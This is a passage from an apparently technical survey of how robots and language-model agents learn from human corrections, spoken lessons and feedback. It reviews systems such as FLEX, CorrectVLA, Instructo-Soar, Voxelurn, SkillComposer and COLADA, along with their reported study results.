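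The two failures came from participants who had given only one correction on the first task. All three who had given at least two succeeded. With six people this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the robot sometimes grasped the cup correctly by luck. Nobody corrected the grasp in those cases, so the library contained no advice when a later grasp went wrong.

In a separate test, an expert gave each program up to five corrections. The robot then succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts, ten at each of eight tasks. When a VLM wrote the corrections, the robot succeeded in 30, about the same as the VLA π0.5 with 29. With the VLM's corrections, the robot did well at folding a cloth but failed to take bread out of a cluttered box. Chen and colleagues suggest that people notice things a camera image doesn't show clearly, such as a gripper about to release an object too far above the surface.

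A non-expert can read most of a skill file and could object to it, though they might not be able to judge the 5-newton value. Other systems store corrections as code. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) aims to turn remarks about one task into functions the robot can reuse in other tasks, such as one for opening doors. Correcting the robot in this way is hard to separate from teaching it a new procedure.

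### Editing what the robot takes into account

Some mistakes happen because the robot isn't considering the right things. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which scores a path as a weighted sum:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each feature φ measures something about the path, such as how close it comes to the laptop, and each weight θ sets how much that counts for or against the path. A language model uses the person's correction to add a feature, make one more general or remove one. Demonstrations then set the weights.

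The researchers illustrate this with a robot carrying coffee. At first only a bowl is in view. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so FLEX adds a feature for the bowl. When a laptop appears, the person says "Don't spill on my laptop", and FLEX adds another. The bowl then turns up next to the laptop, and the two features pull the arm in opposite directions until the person says "Wait, ignore the bowl now" and FLEX removes the bowl feature.

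Next, someone leaves a phone beside the laptop. The robot avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop, so the person sees nothing to correct. Once the laptop is gone, the robot carries the coffee over the phone. When the person says "Don't spill on my phone too", FLEX replaces the laptop feature with one for all electronic devices. A person who judges the robot by its behaviour can't find this kind of mistake until the situation changes.

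Twelve people from a university pool, five with little or no experience with robots, tried FLEX and two simpler methods. They watched a simulated arm, compared its path with the one it should have taken, and typed corrections over five stages. They rated FLEX significantly higher than a method that can only add features on task performance, understanding of their intent, and avoiding unwanted changes. The other method starts with a long list of features and removes some, and FLEX was rated significantly higher than it only on understanding intent. None of the differences in ease of use were significant.

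The researchers, not the participants, chose the preference for each task, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and the participants had to convey it to the robot through their corrections. In a later test, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

FLEX has trouble with unusual wishes because it relies on the language model's common sense to guess what someone means. It also ignores how much a feature matters, so "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" changes nothing if the laptop is already on the list. The language model (GPT-4o) also gets some edits wrong. In 105 simple test cases for each operation, it made 9 errors when adding, 6 when generalising and 4 when removing. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would cause at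 least one wrong edit.

### What one sentence can fix in a frozen policy

All these systems were designed to accept corrections. Many robots instead run a frozen policy, which is a trained policy whose weights no longer change. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which of a frozen policy's mistakes a bystander could correct with a sentence, and built a system called CorrectVLA to find out.

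The researchers first examined how two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, fail. Both had been trained on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, and the researchers ran them on 90 others. One person then sorted every instruction that had led to a failure, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, into four types.

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle bowl in the row | 47% | 50% |
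| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

CorrectVLA is meant only for execution misalignment, where the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. A person watches a video of the failure and writes one sentence. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, converts each part of it into four items: the dimension of movement, the direction, the size and the time window. If the person asks for more downward movement during the second second of the attempt, for example, the result is

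(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0])

The person never enters a number for the size. "Slightly" stands for 30–50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" for 50–80% and "much" for 80–100%, and the language model picks a value within the range. CorrectVLA then adds a bias δ to the policy's own action:

a′ = a + δ,  δ = w · φ(t)

The weight *w* combines direction and size, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window. Suppose *w* is −0.6 and the policy is already moving the hand down at −0.1. At the peak of the correction, the command becomes −0.7. When the window closes, the policy continues alone from wherever the hand is. The correction only has to bring the robot to a position from which the policy can complete the task.

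CorrectVLA then reuses the sentence in later attempts at the same task.

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 40 familiar tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Simulation, 90 new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Real arm, same object, first condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Real arm, same object, second condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Real arm, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

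In simulation, the correction fixed 65 of the 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of the 328 on new ones. The second figure is low mainly because only 64 of the failures on new tasks were due to execution misalignment, and the rest were of the other three types. The correction fixed about half of those 64, even though Kwon and colleagues had written corrections for only four of the 13 instructions involved.

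In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the robot's base, which made it miss objects in much the same way every time. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes take several steps, and the robot never completed more than one step, so improving the size of its movements made no difference.

The simulation results look better than they would in use, because the robot got a corrected second try only after it had failed. A plain second try would also have succeeded now and then, and the study has no such comparison. More importantly, a person who tells a robot to "go down more" can't know which of its next attempts would have gone well anyway. If the robot applies the correction every time, the change in its success rate is

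Δ = p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

where *p* is the share of attempts that used to fail, ρ the share of those that the correction repairs, and β the share of previous successes that it breaks. Kwon and colleagues tried this with a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave. The correction repaired 5 of 9 failures and broke 8 of 41 successes:

Δ = 0.18 · (5/9) − 0.82 · (8/41) = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

The robot succeeded 38 times out of 50, down from 41. A fixed correction therefore suits a robot that nearly always makes the same mistake, like the arm with the moved base, but can harm one that usually gets the task right.

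The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well a non-expert would do. They knew that the system needed a direction, a size and a time, and one of their corrections covered the interval from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds. A non-expert in a kitchen is more likely to say "you missed it". Kwon and colleagues argue that people contribute a sense of how large the error was and when it happened, because GPT-5 mini, given the same videos, corrected none of the failures in up to ten tries. But they gave it only a simple prompt and did not test a stronger model. They doubt that GPT-6 Astra would do much better, because it misjudged heights and angles when it controlled a robot directly. Choosing a correction from a video is a different task, though.

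More than 70% of the failing instructions would need a different kind of correction, such as "the other bowl". A small push to the arm can't make that correction, but a higher-level model that interprets language might, provided the policy then follows the new instruction.

### How long corrections last

Some of these systems discard a correction after using it. Cui and colleagues' joystick returns to its earlier controls at the press of a button, and Sharma and colleagues' planner drops an intermediate goal once the hand reaches it. This suits "tilt down a little bit" but not a preference, which the person would have to repeat every day. CorrectVLA keeps the sentence but doesn't learn from it, so the person has to give a new correction when the task changes or the robot's base moves again.

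An agent that remembers a correction can apply it too broadly. Sharma and colleagues' planner keeps "go slower" permanently, even if the person meant it only while the mug was full. ARCHITECT reads every skill file before every task, including any that don't apply. FLEX might generalise from the laptop to everything electrical. The robot would then also avoid an electric kettle and could no longer fetch the mug behind it.

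One remedy is to store the reason for a correction along with the correction. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a connector that jams. If the robot learned to adjust its push because it measured resistance, it shouldn't repeat the adjustment when the jam is caused by misaligned parts. The survey also argues that different lessons should expire at different times. A new tool, for example, may change how hard the robot has to push without changing the order of assembly.

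*OopsieRecover* (2026) turns each correction into a program that detects the mistake and steers the VLA away from it. With eight corrections, the robot succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers used the same number to retrain the policy. A program learned from one correction about the steam handle of a coffee machine also prevented a collision in all ten new scenes. However, the researchers deliberately drove the arm towards the handle in each of those scenes, so the test doesn't measure how often the program would intervene when there was no danger.

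Stored facts go out of date too. *CarryOn* (2026) moved objects while leaving their old positions in a robot's memory. A trial succeeded only if the robot recorded the new position and deleted the old one, which it did in 76 of 88 trials with text requests and 77 of 88 with image requests. The robot could make these corrections by looking, but it can't see that someone no longer minds where the coffee goes, so the person has to tell it.

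### Taking a correction back

A correction is easiest to withdraw when the system stores it separately. A person can tell FLEX to ignore the bowl, and someone could delete one of ARCHITECT's skill files. In Sharma and colleagues' system, each constraint is a term in a sum, so removing one would restore the previous objective exactly, though their procedure only adds terms.

Once a correction has changed a policy's weights, it is no longer a separate item that can be deleted. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied this problem with two simulated robots that several scripted users corrected in turn, with retraining after each session. The researchers then tried to remove one user's influence. Their standard for success was the robot they could produce by rerunning the whole simulation without that user.

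The obvious method is to delete the user's data and retrain on everything else at once. In one of the two simulations, this left the robot about 1.3 times as far from the standard as random variation in training would explain. This happened because retraining on everything at once ignores the order of the sessions, and later sessions have more influence on the final policy. When the researchers repeated the remaining sessions in their original order, the result was as close to the standard as random variation allowed.

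That worked only if users took over completely when they corrected the robot. If they merely nudged it, the recorded action was a mixture:

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

Suppose Anna has taught the robot to move at 20 cm per second, and Ben, who prefers 10, nudges it with α = 0.3. The recorded speed is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 cm per second. Deleting Anna's data leaves this recorded speed unchanged, although without Anna the robot might have moved at 10 and Ben would have had nothing to correct. None of the methods that Pathak and Krishna tested could fully remove the first user's influence when the nudges were moderately strong.

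Continuing to train the robot without a user doesn't fully remove that user's influence either. In one test, a user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, while all the other users preferred the second gap. After that user was removed and the robot had gone through eight more rounds of correction, it still chose the removed user's gap 10 percentage points more often than it should have, down from 66. The user's old corrections were still in the stored data that the robot reused in training. When the researchers deleted them, the difference fell to 1 point.

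These users corrected the robot's actions rather than its instructions, and they never changed their minds. A spoken correction in Shi and colleagues' system is probably closer to a takeover than to a nudge, because the person's sentence replaces the robot's instruction. If so, an operator with a complete log could remove one person's corrections by repeating the training without them. The log would have to include the order of the sessions and the random seeds. It would also contain that person's corrections, so the operator would have to delete the log afterwards, along with every copy of the policy saved since the person's first session.

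## Can an agent learn new words and tasks from conversation?

A correction helps only if the robot already understands most of what the person wants. If someone asks the kitchen robot to "clear the worktop" and it has never learned what clearing involves, the person has to teach it the command first. The lesson should also work for other dishes in other places. Researchers call this interactive task learning. It is hard to derive a general rule from one example, and to limit the damage when the rule is wrong.

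### One lesson, step by step

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, an agent that controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons and a lamp. The agent could already move to a table, open and close its hand, and move its arm up, down or above an object. It also had perfect information about what was in the room.

In one lesson, the teacher types "Pick up the red block." The agent doesn't know an action called "pick up", so it creates an empty one that takes a single object and asks how to perform it. The teacher answers "Move to the yellow table", and the agent goes there. The next instruction, to move the arm above the red block, fails because the arm is too low, so the agent asks for help again. When the teacher says "Move up", the agent works out that raising the arm makes the previous command possible, and it will do this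 unprompted from then on. The teacher then has it move down, close the hand and move up, and tells it the task is finished.

So far the agent has only memorised the steps. It can't work out why going to the yellow table helped until it knows what "pick up" is meant to achieve. It guesses the goal by listing everything that has changed since the command: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and the hand and block are in the air. The teacher can remove items from this list, for instance by telling the agent that it doesn't need to be at the yellow table.

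With the goal settled, the agent replays each instruction in an internal model of the room and keeps only the facts on which success depended. Grasping the block worked because the robot had gone to the table where the block was, the block was small enough, and the hand had been open. The colour of the table made no difference. "Move to the yellow table" therefore becomes a general rule:

```
if   the task is to pick up an object
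and  the object is small and on a table
and  the hand is open
then move to that table
```

The agent can now pick up a green block from another table. Because each rule depends on the current situation, the agent can also start halfway through the task or react if another robot takes the block.

Huffman and Laird use another example to show why memorising isn't enough. Someone asks a robot to block open an office door and tells it to pick up a red block. A robot that memorises this will look for a red block every time. It doesn't matter that the object is red or a block, but its weight matters, although nobody mentioned it. A robot that can explain why the block holds the door open can learn to use any object heavier than, say, five pounds.

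The agent can explain a step only if it already knows enough about the world. When Huffman and Laird removed its knowledge that closing the hand around a block means holding it, the explanation failed, and the agent fell back on rules of thumb. The resulting rules applied only to blocks, and they included blocks too big to grasp. The teacher could fix this by editing the agent's proposed conditions, but would have to notice that one about size was missing.

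How the teacher divides up a task also affects how quickly the agent generalises. Explaining every step of "pick up" straight after the lesson made the robot stand still for about 11 seconds. Explaining one step per repetition cut the longest pause to about 2 seconds, but a task of *N* steps then needed *N* repetitions. If the teacher arranges the steps in *H* levels of equally sized subtasks, the number falls to

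H · N^(1/H)

Teaching nine steps as three subtasks of three steps each takes 2 · 3 = 6 repetitions instead of nine. So a teacher who wants the robot to clear the worktop would do better to teach "put away a mug" first.

### Learning words from a few examples

Instructo-Soar started with the words for its robot's surroundings. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that had to learn them. The paper appeared online in 2025, but the work dates from about 2012. The agent used a real robot arm and a depth camera to move foam blocks between four places on a table, which the researchers called the stove, dishwasher, garbage and pantry.

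A single command could lead to several lessons. When told to store the orange triangle, the agent first asked what kind of property "orange" was. The teacher answered that it was a colour and clicked on an orange object in the camera image as an example. The agent then asked for the goal of "store". The teacher said the goal was for the object to be in the pantry, but the agent didn't know "in" either, so the teacher showed it an example. The agent kept a stack of unfinished questions and returned to "store" once it had learned "in". The teacher then named the steps, and the agent worked out why they led to the goal, much as Instructo-Soar did.

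To learn a preposition, the agent recorded how two objects were arranged along each of three axes. After one example of "left of", in which the objects were level with each other, it accepted only that arrangement. It learned that only the left-right axis mattered after a second example with one object further forward and a third with that object further back. To put something to the left of the pantry, it used the average distance from the examples. It learned "left" only as seen from the teacher's side of the table, so the teacher had to teach the word again if the viewpoint changed.

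| What the agent learned | Average number of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words | 1 per colour | 100% correct |
| Size words | 1.5 per size | 100% correct |
| Shape words | 12.9 per shape | 96% correct |
| Prepositions | 3.17 per preposition | 94% correct |
| Verbs | 1.26 per type of command | All test commands carried out |

These are far fewer than the hundreds of utterances that Matuszek thought too many for an ordinary user. But the tests had only four colours, two sizes and four shapes. Engineers had also decided in advance which properties the agent could measure, as they had in the system that learned words for toys on a table.

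### Conversations as training data

In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019), Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from the questions it had to ask anyway. The agent could go to a room, deliver an object to a person or move an object between rooms. It started with 44 sentences that an experimenter had labeled with their meanings in about two hours. Its initial vocabulary included some descriptive words, such as "yellow", but it had no examples of objects they described.

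For each part of a task, such as the object or the destination, the agent keeps a probability for every possible answer. It updates these after each reply:

new belief = (1 − ρ) · old belief + ρ · evidence from the reply

For answers to open questions, ρ is 0.5, so if the agent had given a destination a probability of 0.2 and the reply supports it at 0.8, the probability rises to 0.5. The conversation ends when the user has confirmed every part of the task. The agent then pairs the user's first sentence with the confirmed task, searches for a parse that would have produced that task, and adds it to the parser's training data. This lets users label sentences without knowing anything about parsers.

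When a user says an unknown descriptive word, such as "rattling", the agent asks whether it describes a property of things, and then whether it means the same as a word the agent already knows. If it doesn't, the agent asks for objects that rattle and objects that don't. Before the experiments, a robot had photographed 32 objects and recorded sounds and forces while grasping, lifting, lowering, dropping, pressing and pushing them. The agent trains a separate classifier on each type of recording and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The sound of a dropped object counts most for "rattling", and the photograph counts most for "yellow".

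The researchers recruited crowdworkers, 150 at a time, to give the agent commands in a simulated office. During training, the agent learned 25 new concepts and some synonyms. The researchers then compared the untrained agent with one that had learned only concepts and one that had also retrained its parser. Workers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would use such a robot.

| Measure | Untrained | Concepts only | Concepts and parser |
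|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, going to a room | 3.09 | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| Rating, delivering an object | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| Rating, moving an object | 3.37 | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| Questions, going to a room | 3.02 | 4.05 | 1.35 |
| Questions, delivering an object | 6.81 | 8.16 | 7.50 |
| Questions, moving an object | 22.3 | 23.5 | 19.6 |

Only the fully trained agent was rated significantly higher than the untrained one, and its ratings were still below the middle of the scale. None of the changes in the number of questions were significant. The researchers counted questions only in conversations that reached the right task, and most did not. On average, 42% of workers succeeded in sending the robot to a room, 39% in having it deliver an object and 9.5% in having it move one. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people prefer the trained agent, but little that it understands them faster.

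Thomason and colleagues also transferred the agent to a real robot for a single demonstration. An experimenter asked it to move a rattling container from a lounge to Bob's office. The experimenter then held up a pill jar and a container of beans as examples of "rattling", and a water bottle as a counterexample. The robot went to the lounge, chose a rattling container and delivered it. It had learned the word from objects in one room and used it in another, although it had handled all the objects beforehand.

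### Commands defined by a community

Many people can share the work of teaching a robot hundreds of commands, which one person may not have the patience to do alone. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, tested this with Voxelurn, a program in which users type commands to build structures from coloured cubes. Voxelurn starts with a small programming language, called the core language. When a user types a command that the program can't interpret, it prompts the user to define it in terms the program can already interpret.

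One user defined a palm tree as a brown trunk, a move to the top and some leaves. The user defined the trunk as adding brown cubes on top three times, and another definition turned that phrase into the core command `repeat 3 [add brown top]`. Anyone could then ask for a palm tree, or use one to define something bigger.

The program also generalises from a definition. If someone defines "add red top times 3" as `repeat 3 [add red top]`, it looks for parts that occur on both sides and replaces them with blanks:

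add C D times N → repeat N [add C D]

A times N → repeat N [A]

*C* stands for any colour, *D* for any direction, *N* for any number and *A* for any action. The second rule lets a user type "move left times 5", although nobody has defined that command. When several interpretations fit, the program ranks them with

p(d | x, u) ∝ exp(θ · φ(d, x, u))

Here *d* is an interpretation, *x* is the sentence and *u* is the user. The features φ include who wrote each definition and whether anyone else has used it. The weights θ change whenever a user picks one of the results offered, so the program can learn that a user prefers one person's definitions to another's.

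Seventy crowdworkers built 230 structures over three days. Of the last 10,000 accepted commands, 85.9% used language the community had added. This is strong evidence that people will define commands and reuse them. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners, because the first users had to learn the core language before they could define anything. Cubes are also much easier to handle than mugs, because the program has each cube's exact position and never drops one.

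*Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (2020) applied the idea to robotics, with a parser that can return "not sure" instead of guessing.

Some people can't break a task into steps but can describe what they see. Nguyen and colleagues introduced a method for such teachers in 2021, called Interactive Learning from Activity Description (ILIAD). The teacher gives an instruction, watches the attempt and describes what the agent did. If the kitchen robot puts the mug in the sink instead of on the shelf, the teacher says, "You put the mug in the sink." The robot now has a correct example of a different instruction. It still doesn't know how to reach the shelf, so the method depends on the robot trying enough different things to find useful behaviour.

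### New functions for a language model

A language model starts with a rough meaning for words like "pack" or "tidy up", so people mainly need to teach it how they want a particular robot to do these tasks. *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) lets people teach a robot during a shared task. As in *Code as Policies*, a language model controls the robot by calling functions. According to *ProVox* (2025), a later system built on *Vocal Sandbox*, a person explains an unfamiliar request by breaking it into steps, and the language model turns the request and steps into a new function, such as `pack(obj)`, with a description and a note on what kind of input it takes. The robot can use the function immediately.

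This is the same lesson as "pick up the red block", but the method of generalising is different. Instructo-Soar identified which facts had mattered, whereas here the language model selects which words to replace with blanks. The blank in `pack(obj)` accepts any object, so the function's inputs alone don't stop the robot from trying to pack an object too big for the bag.

In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) tried to remove the need for people to teach the agent. Their system works in a simulator for care robots and starts with five functions, including one for grasping an object and one for letting go. One language model writes a program for each request, and another checks whether the program does what the user asked and sends it back if it doesn't. A further check rejects malformed programs. The system then searches all accepted programs for recurring sequences and turns them into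 new functions, called macros. For example, if three programs each contain "grasp, move, release", they use nine calls. Replacing each sequence with a macro reduces the total to six, three calls to define the macro and three to use it. A language model names the macros, typically with names like `move_and_place_object` and `hand_object_to_user`.

Twelve people with little or no experience in robotics or programming used SkillComposer and a simpler system without the judge or macros.

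| Task | Success, simpler system | Success, SkillComposer | Requests, simpler system | Requests, SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% | 92% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% | 92% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed a person | 75% | 67% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Eleven of the twelve participants preferred SkillComposer, although none of the differences in their ratings were significant. One participant said that a single request was enough where the simpler system needed six or seven. But most of the benefit probably came from the judge rather than learning. In a separate test of requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the language model alone succeeded 2% of the time. Adding macros raised this to 4%, adding the judge to 98%, and adding both to 100%. The macros mainly shortened the programs, from an average of 10.4 calls to 5.5.

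### What a wrong lesson does later

A mistaken lesson can do more damage than a mistaken correction, which may spoil one attempt, because the lesson can affect every later task that uses it. The consequences depend on what the system stores and how it decides to reuse it.

| System | What it stores | How it finds a lesson again |
|---|---|---|
| Instructo-Soar | The goal of each task and a rule for each step | Applies the rules whose conditions fit the situation |
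| Mohan and colleagues | Examples of each word, and goals and rules for verbs | Looks up the word |
| Thomason and colleagues | A retrained parser and a set of classifiers per concept | Parses the sentence, then runs the classifiers |
| Voxelurn | Definitions, with the author of each | Ranks the interpretations that fit, partly by user |
| Vocal Sandbox | Functions with descriptions | A language model chooses from the list |
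| SkillComposer | All accepted programs and up to ten macros | A language model receives the whole list with each request |
| COLADA | A description of each skill and a small set of weights | Compares descriptions, then asks the user |

Instructo-Soar can add to its knowledge but can't correct it. Huffman and Laird list dealing with incorrect knowledge among the requirements the agent doesn't meet. For example, if the teacher forgets to remove "at the yellow table" from the goal, the agent could lift a block from another table and not recognise that it has finished. Only the agent can start a lesson, and it does so only when it gets stuck. If it does the wrong thing without getting stuck, it doesn't ask for help, and the teacher can't interrupt.

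In Voxelurn, one user's mistake can affect all users. Wang and colleagues found that when users could redefine the core language, "red" came to mean many different colours, and the ambiguity spread uncontrollably to other commands, so they locked the core language. Users could still write poor definitions on top of it, but the ranking favours definitions that people choose.

An agent can also learn something wrong without anyone noticing at the time. During training, Thomason and colleagues' agent learned from users that "tall" was a synonym of "long", so it used one set of classifiers for both words. This is harmless for many objects, but a robot asked for the tall glass might consider a long, flat dish. More lessons weren't always better. By the end of the last round of training, the parser matched its training conversations too closely (overfitting), so the researchers tested an earlier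 version. They also assumed that users were cooperative and truthful, and noted that a robot in the real world would have to detect users who aren't.

In SkillComposer, the second language model, rather than the user, decides whether to save a program. It makes this decision before the program runs, and Woods and Seifi describe no step that removes the program from the collection if it then fails or the user dislikes the result. Macros may also have lowered the success rate on some requests. On requests about position, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, the success rate was 76% with the judge alone and 40% with the judge and macros. This difference could be chance, because results varied widely between requests and runs, but a language model might well use an existing macro when a request calls for something slightly different.

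COLADA, which Gu, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024) present in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue*, keeps lessons apart. It learns movements, and each skill has its own small set of weights, called an adapter, on top of a network that all skills share. To learn skill *K* + 1, the system minimises

L = ‖π(o; ψ₀, ψ_{K+1}) − a*‖

where *o* is what the robot observes, *a\** the movement the person demonstrated, ψ₀ the shared weights and ψ_{K+1} the new adapter. Training changes only the new adapter. In one simulated test, the robot still succeeded at its old skills 61% of the time after learning new ones. Without adapters, this figure was 9%, because the new lessons had overwritten the old. Separate adapters should also make a bad lesson easy to delete, unlike the corrections that Pathak and Krishna tried to remove from a policy's weights.

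A robot that keeps its skills separate can still pick the wrong one. COLADA compares the description of the skill it needs with the descriptions of the skills it has, and counts two as a match if their similarity is at least 0.95. But "spread the butter" and "spread the jam" may have similar wording and need different amounts of pressure. The robot therefore proposes the skill to the user before using it, and asks for a demonstration if the user declines.

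### When words are not enough

Speech was enough for Instructo-Soar because every task was a combination of movements the robot could already make. The same is true of Voxelurn, where the only actions are placing, moving, recolouring and removing cubes. A teacher can explain "clear the worktop" in words if the robot can already pick up a mug and put it down. But no sequence of commands like "move up" and "close the hand" will teach it to spread butter, because spreading depends on continuous changes in pressure and angle that the teacher couldn't put into words.

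Words for things are harder to teach through conversation alone. The teacher in Mohan and colleagues' experiment had to point at something orange, and the experimenter with the real robot had to hold up a jar that rattled. A person can define "breakfast things" in words as mugs, bowls and spoons, but an agent needs an example to start learning a word for a colour, texture or sound, unless a pretrained model already supplies the meaning.

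Vocal Sandbox is designed around this division. According to the *Vocal Sandbox* project page, people teach plans by speaking and new movements by marking points on objects or demonstrating. SkillComposer can't be taught new movements this way, because its macros can only recombine the five original functions. It did slightly worse than the simpler system at feeding a person, a task in which participants often needed small adjustments near the end.

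Gu and colleagues studied the switch from speech to demonstration with 16 people, who asked a robot arm to make a sandwich. The robot could do some of the steps but had never learned to pour pepper or apply butter. When it reached an unknown step, it said so and asked for help. It could identify what kind of skill it lacked by watching the person do the step by hand, but it could not learn how to move its own arm that way. So the person had to steer the arm through the movement with a hand controller, and three such demonstrations were enough.

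The participants returned at least a day later, because training took more than five hours. The robot performed the new skill in all 16 cases and completed 13 of the 16 sandwiches. A version that asked the person to help with the unknown step every time completed 14, so learning didn't make the robot more reliable. But participants, who wrote emails while the robot worked, could spend a significantly larger share of their time on email in the second session with the robot that had learned.

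The participants averaged half a year of experience in robotics but nearly five years in computer science, so they don't count as non-experts in the sense used here. Engineers had also programmed how the robot picked up and put down its tools. They left out chopping because the arm's collision protection would have stopped it each time the blade hit the board.

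## What do untrained people say, and when should the agent ask?

Researchers who test a robot often write the instructions themselves, as Kwon and colleagues did with CorrectVLA, and they know what information the robot needs. Untrained people leave things out, so the robot has to guess or ask. Studies of real non-experts are mostly small, but they give some idea of what people leave out and how they react when a robot guesses wrong.

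### How non-experts word a request

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people with limited experience of robots to type instructions for a pair of robot arms. Each person had one of three kitchen tasks: setting a table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing cups and a bowl into a box. A language model, GPT-5.1, turned each request into a plan, which the person could watch in a simulator before running it on the real arms.

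Some requests left out a detail the robot needed. The table-setting task called for a spoon to the right of a bowl, and one participant asked the robot to use its right arm to move the spoon "5 inches from the bowl". This request gives a distance but no side, unless "right arm" was meant to indicate the side. The participant rewrote the request three times and changed the landmark from the bowl to the centre of the table, but never stated the side. Another participant told the robot to move a cup right, then forward, without saying how far. "Right" also depends on whose viewpoint the robot uses.

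People also rely on what has just happened. One participant had the robot put a cup in the box, then asked it to move "the other cup". A listener has to remember the first request to know which cup that is. The forklift experiment by Kollar and colleagues showed that even a human listener can't always tell what someone meant.

Requests also vary in how much they cover. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) gives the example of a forklift operator, who can follow both "grab a pallet" and "tilt back a little bit". Earlier systems assumed that all commands were equally detailed. A robot that plans everything in small movements has to search through an enormous number of them to grab a pallet, while one that plans only in large steps has no step for a slight tilt. The paper's system has a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, and matches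 each command to the appropriate level before planning. It responded within one second on 90% of the tasks, while the methods it was compared with took over 20 seconds on half of them.

Schroder and colleagues saw people choose different levels for the same task. Of 35 participants, 28 wrote out the whole task at once and then changed details, 21 tried one part at a time and combined the parts at the end, and 10 kept adding parts to a growing request. These groups overlap because people switched between approaches. Non-experts can therefore divide up a task without instruction, as Wang (2020) also found in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. But they don't always pick the level that works best. Some participants who couldn't get an object into the right place kept rewording their request when they could have typed in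 a position.

Non-experts can also be wrong about why a robot failed. Six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans. The language model's output varies from run to run, and it sometimes ordered the steps in a way that left an arm too awkwardly bent to reach its target. The participants had no way of knowing this, and one was still confused afterwards about why the same prompts had worked in the first trial but failed in the next two. A user in that position may keep rewording a request when the wording isn't the problem.

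Participants tended to do better in later trials, and 22 of them mentioned feeling more proficient. One said that by the third trial they had started to learn which command words helped the robot. The language people use in their first ten minutes may therefore differ from what they use a week later.

### Praise depends on how the agent has been behaving

Non-experts also teach by reacting to what the agent does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested the natural assumption that "good" means the action was right and "bad" means it was wrong. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones.

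The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it walked straight across the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round it took the same safe detour in all three groups. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). These are their ratings of the first step of the third round.

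| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Median rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the green squares | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright: took the safe detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good: took the best route | −18 | −10.8 |

People tended to praise a step when it improved on the agent's earlier behaviour and to criticise it otherwise. This is a problem for any agent that assumes feedback depends only on the action itself. The robot in the 2014 experiment by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, for example, assumed that a trainer was equally likely to punish a wrong move however the robot had behaved before.

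The 2017 paper proposes that feedback is closer to a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Q(s, a)* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as usual. *V(s)* is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore positive when *a* is better than the agent's usual behavior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the mug in the sink is worth 2, putting it on the worktop below the shelf is worth 5, and putting it on the shelf is worth 10. While the robot nearly always uses the sink, the worktop has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3, and the person says "good". Once the robot nearly always uses the shelf, the worktop has an advantage of about 5 − 10 = −5, and the person says "bad". The person has been consistent, but a robot that stored the first "good" as a permanent fact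 about the worktop would learn something the person never meant.

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is a learning algorithm based on this idea. After each piece of feedback *f*, it changes the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

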